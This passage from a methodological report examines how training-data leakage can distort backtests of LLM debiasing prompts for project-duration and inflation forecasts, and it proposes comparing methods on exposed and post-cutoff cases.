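| Plain request | 0.51 | 18 months | 0.2 | 0.41 | 20 months |
| Premortem | 0.30 | 22 months | 0.1 | 0.27 | 23 months |
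| Outside view | 0.45 | 19 months | 0.6 | 0.18 | 25 months |

The tester would choose the outside-view prompt. On a new project, where the model has no outcome to remember, this prompt would add about one month to the plain estimate, while the premortem would add about four. With these shortfalls, and w = 0.1 for the premortem, the outside-view prompt scores better in the backtest whenever its w is above 0.4.

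The backtest would rank the three prompts correctly if w were the same for all prompts and all projects, but it can misrank them if w varies between projects, even when it doesn't vary between prompts. In the earlier example of ten projects, the honest estimates were 10% too short for eight ordinary projects and 40% too short for two notorious overruns. Method A halves the log error on the overruns, and method B halves it on the ordinary projects. Without leakage, A is slightly better, with an average error of 0.135 against 0.144. If leakage affects only the two overruns, with w = 0.5 under both methods, the averages become 0.110 for A and 0.093 for B. B now ranks first because leakage has already corrected part of the error on the overruns, which leaves less for A to correct.

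The danger grows with the number of prompts tested. If a tester writes 40 prompts, or generates them with a program, and keeps the one with the best backtest score, the tester is selecting for a high w as well as a low β.

### Hidden differences and a useful correction that looks harmful

Heavy leakage can also make all methods look alike. With w = 0.9 for each of the three prompts, the estimates for the county's system would be 28.5, 29.1 and 28.7 months. A model that outputs whole months would give 29 for all three prompts. The tester might conclude that debiasing makes no difference, although leakage had left almost no optimism to remove.

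A different problem affects methods that adjust the estimate after the model has given it. One of these is an uplift, a fixed factor by which planners multiply an estimate to allow for past overruns. The table applies an uplift of 1.5 to an honest estimate and to one that relies heavily on memory:

| Source of the estimate | Before the uplift | Log error | After the uplift | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
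| Honest | 18 months | −0.51 | 27 months | −0.11 |
| Mostly remembered | 28 months | −0.07 | 42 months | +0.34 |

The uplift removes most of the error in the honest estimate but makes the remembered estimate a year too long. In this example, the uplift looks harmful in a backtest once the estimate before the uplift is above about 24.5 months, which requires a w of about 0.6.

Tuning the uplift on the backtest doesn't help. Raising 28 months to 30 takes a factor of 1.07, which would raise a leak-free estimate of 18 months for a new project only to about 19.

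### Prompts that might retrieve the case itself

Debiasing prompts in particular could plausibly have a high w, but this is only a hypothesis. With an outside-view prompt, the model lists similar projects and how long they took. If its training data covered the county's records system, that system may be among the closest matches. Masking the county's name would not necessarily prevent this, because the model could list "a county system that took about 30 months" as a comparison without identifying it as the same project.

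A tester using a premortem prompt asks the model for causes of failure. A model trained on news of the supplier's delay may put the old records at the top of its list and lengthen its estimate accordingly. The tester would see a sensible list of risks and might conclude that the premortem improved the forecast.

These prompts could also have the opposite effect and lower w, because reasoning about other projects might draw the model away from a date it would otherwise have repeated. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for plans.

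The risk is more concrete when the model can search the web. An outside-view prompt would probably make the model run more searches for similar projects, and each search could return later information that the date filter missed.

### Step-by-step reasoning on seen and unseen questions

The study of simulated ignorance provides the best evidence that a prompt can help on new questions and hurt on remembered ones. Li and colleagues asked for forecasts in four ways, with or without a request to reason step by step and with or without the date instruction.

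Without the date instruction, step-by-step reasoning worsened the models' scores on questions from before their training cutoffs and improved their scores on later questions. A tester with only the older questions would have rejected a prompt that helps with new ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a direct answer retrieves the outcome it has memorized, and that writing out its reasoning disrupts this retrieval. The disruption would reduce accuracy only when the model has memorized the outcome. In this report's terms, reasoning lowered both w and the honest error. The explanation fits that pattern, but Li and colleagues did not measure retrieval directly.

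Step-by-step reasoning made little difference when the prompt included the date instruction, and Li and colleagues think this is because the instruction had already disrupted the shortcut. If so, a method's w depends on the rest of the prompt, and testers can't assume that a value measured under one set of instructions will hold under another.

This result may not apply to outside-view and premortem prompts. They direct the model to recall similar cases or causes of failure, so they may encourage retrieval even if a general instruction to reason disrupts it.

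### Assuming that leakage is the same for every prompt

Another response is to assume that leakage affects all prompts equally and study only the differences between them. Stevanović (2026) states this assumption in *Who Saw It Coming?*. The paper examines why forecasters missed the surge in American inflation in 2021, when it averaged 6.93%, and whether experience of the 1970s would have helped.

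Stevanović had Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o forecast inflation in the role of an economist. The "experienced" persona had worked since the early 1970s and remembered that decade's high inflation. The "young" persona had started in the mid-2000s and had known mostly low inflation. A neutral prompt gave no career history. Each prompt came with the economic data available in January, April, July or October 2021, and Stevanović ran it five times on each model.

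These personas resemble a debiasing prompt. A tester could just as easily tell a model that it is a manager who has seen twenty records systems run late.

Both models had almost certainly read about the inflation of 2021 in training. Stevanović assumes that this knowledge shifts every persona's forecast by the same number of percentage points, so that it cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. These are the average forecasts for the whole of 2021:

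| Data available in | Experienced | Young | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 |
| April 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 |
| October 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 |

Stevanović identifies the main threat to the assumption as a "treatment-contamination interaction", in which one persona's description triggers memories that another's does not. For example, the experienced persona's prompt mentions the 1970s oil embargo and stagflation, as do many articles about 2021.

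One of Stevanović's three defences is that these terms also appear in textbooks unrelated to 2021, and that later commentary on 2021 also mentions the 2008 financial crisis, which is part of the young persona's description. This makes a difference in recall less certain but doesn't rule it out.

The gap narrowed over the year because of arithmetic, so the narrowing does not rule out a fixed difference in memory, as another defence claims it does. By October, the data covered nine of the twelve months, and those months count equally in both personas' averages. For the remaining three months, the experienced persona's forecasts averaged 5.5% and the young persona's 4.0%. That gap of 1.5 points is about as large as the one in January, and it shrinks to 0.38 only when spread over the whole year.

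The remaining defence is that the neutral prompt's forecasts always fell between the other two. If the references to the 1970s alone triggered the memory, the neutral prompt should have produced the same forecasts as the young persona, so the result is some evidence against this simplest form of the problem. It is still consistent with leakage if one description encouraged recall and the other discouraged it.

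Whether the assumption holds also depends on how leakage acts. If leakage adds the same number of points to every forecast, it cancels out of the comparison. Under convex pull, leakage moves each forecast toward the outcome by w times the honest forecast's distance from it, so forecasts that start further away move more. Even if w is the same for both methods, the measured gap is 1 − w times the honest gap. With w = 0.5, January's gap of 1.45 points would correspond to an honest gap of 2.9.

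Unequal weights alone could create a gap between the personas' forecasts. If both personas would have forecast 2% in January without leakage, weights of 0.38 and 0.085 would produce the published forecasts of 3.87% and 2.42%.

I still expect the personas to have some genuine effect, because real people differed in the same direction. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% and those under 40 expected 3.0%. But the experiment can't show how large the effect is in the models. Repeating it for a period after both models' cutoffs would be a much better test of the assumption than the narrowing gap.

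### Prompts compared on unseen questions

A comparison without leakage gives an idea of how large the real differences between prompts are. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. The question set dates from 8 December 2024 and the outcomes followed later that month, both after the latest training cutoff among the models, which was July 2024.

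They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt simply asked for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed one thing. The table shows some of the results, with negative changes in the Brier score marking an improvement:

| Change to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 | 45.3% |
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 | 42.7% |
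| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 42.8% |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 43.5% |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 46.9% |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | 44.3% |
| Reason in explicitly Bayesian terms | +0.030 | 47.6% |
| Propose several answers, then choose one | +0.033 | 47.0% |

In the main analysis, only the two harmful changes at the bottom were statistically significant. A simpler analysis found three significant improvements, but it ignored that forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The improvements came from the prompts about similar cases and historical frequency, and from one that asked the model to identify a general principle before answering.

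In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, borrowed others from published forecasting research, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again no prompt was significantly better than the control, and one written by experienced human forecasters was significantly worse, by 0.023.

Leakage in a backtest could easily hide differences this small. The four models' Brier scores averaged about 0.22. For a leak-free score at that level, the convex-pull formula implies that raising w from zero to 0.03 would improve the score by 0.014, as much as the best prompt did. In Zhang and Stadie's twin experiment, planting a single document per question improved scores by about 0.01. If Schoenegger and colleagues had used questions from before the cutoffs, their ranking might mostly have reflected how well each prompt drew out remembered answers.

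The results are a weak guide to how well the methods would work on plans. Some questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, leave little room for any method to help. "Yes" doesn't mean success on such questions, so a lower average forecast doesn't indicate less optimism. The combined prompt in the second study asks the model to imagine both that the event has happened and that it hasn't, whereas Klein's premortem assumes failure.

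A prompt that makes little difference on such questions could still add several months to the estimate for a records system. But nobody appears to have published a test of outside-view or premortem prompts on real project plans that controls for leakage.

### A measure that needs no outcomes

Leakage would not matter if a tester could measure optimism without using real outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, try to do this with invented scenarios from everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. They ask a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. From the answers they calculate

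skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They interpret a positive skew as optimism. On 60 pairs of questions, 14 of 16 models had a positive skew of 4.2 to 16.6 points. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had skews of −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the models repeated it and the skew was zero.

The projects in the scenarios are fictional, so their outcomes can't be in the models' training data. This makes the benchmark attractive for comparing debiasing prompts, and Cho and Koshiyama tried one. They warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They describe this as removing about a third of the model's 10.0-point skew. But the skew combines two averages, so if the estimates of success and failure both fell by about 3.6 points, the skew would have fallen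 by 7.2 points.

A more serious problem is what the formula measures. It can be rewritten as

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two probabilities therefore leaves the skew unchanged. A model that gives the county's system a 70% chance of being on time and a 45% chance of being late has a skew of +15. A model that reverses those probabilities has the same skew, although it is far more pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15, which they would count as pessimism.

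A positive skew means that a model overstates the combined chance of the two outcomes it is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's estimates of success and failure were both too high to be consistent. They also say that the skew measures whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, not how accurate they are. For example, a model that gives every project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is perfectly consistent, no matter how many projects fail.

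The warning to GPT-5.4 may have made its answers more consistent, but the benchmark can't measure whether it made them more realistic. Applying the formula to real past projects wouldn't solve this problem. If leakage pulled both probabilities towards the outcome with the same w, the skew would be multiplied by 1 − w, so a model would again look less biased on cases it remembered.

They also added one sentence of favourable or unfavourable background to each scenario, such as whether a company's founder had ten years of experience or none. The average estimate differed between the two versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. These differences are much larger than the effect of the warning. Anyone comparing prompts therefore needs to give every method exactly the same project description, because one extra sentence could change the estimate more than the method being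 tested does.

### Testing every method on both kinds of case

A fair comparison uses two groups of projects. The exposed cases are older projects whose outcomes the model may have learned in training, and the post-cutoff cases started and ended after its training cutoff. The tester applies every method to both groups. If the three invented prompts had the same honest shortfalls in each group, the results would be:

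| Prompt | Shortfall on exposed cases | Shortfall on post-cutoff cases | Improvement on exposed cases | Improvement on post-cutoff cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.41 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Premortem | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Outside view | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The tester should commit, before seeing any scores, to choosing a method by its results on the post-cutoff cases. The exposed cases are for detecting leakage. Here the outside-view prompt's advantage over the plain request is 0.17 larger on exposed cases than on post-cutoff ones. This is a form of difference-in-differences, with a second prompt in place of a second model. In this example the tester could also calculate w for the outside-view prompt, as 1 − 0.18/0.45 = 0.6.

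The calculation requires that, without leakage, each method would help as much in one group as in the other. The exposed projects should therefore match the post-cutoff ones in kind and length, which in practice means they should be short. The tester can again include unfinished projects by asking for the probability of completion within a fixed time.

Even with well-matched projects, part of the difference may be legitimate. An outside-view prompt relies on what the model learned in training about similar projects, and the training data may contain more about those that resemble the older cases. The tester can look for signs of actual recall by probing for memorized information under each prompt.

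To probe for leakage, the tester keeps the debiasing method's instructions but asks when the project finished instead of asking for an estimate. The instructions to list similar projects or causes of failure are kept because they might trigger the model's memory of the outcome. Each probe needs its own session so that it can't influence an estimate.

Suppose the outside-view prompt produces the correct month for 12 of 50 exposed projects, and the plain request does so for only four of those 12. This would be good evidence that the outside-view prompt leads the model to recall more outcomes. But some prompts may only make the model more willing to guess, so the tester should run the same probes on the post-cutoff cases, where any correct date is a guess.

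The tester should also check whether the written answers include the project itself in the model's list of similar projects, or cite causes of delay that became known only after the as-of date. If either appears under even one method, the tester should recalculate every method's scores without that project. Removing it only where the leak was visible would mean scoring the methods on different sets of projects.

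A test with few post-cutoff cases can reliably detect only large differences between methods. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, starting from historical frequencies improved the Brier score by 0.011 on average, but the effect had a standard deviation of 0.106 across forecasts. If it varied as much across projects, a test with 50 post-cutoff projects and one model could reliably detect only differences of about 0.04 or more, and detecting a difference of 0.011 would take about 730 projects. Fewer would be enough to test methods that change plan estimates substantially, but 50 projects are too few to rank methods whose post-cutoff scores are close together, even if their scores on the exposed cases are far apart.
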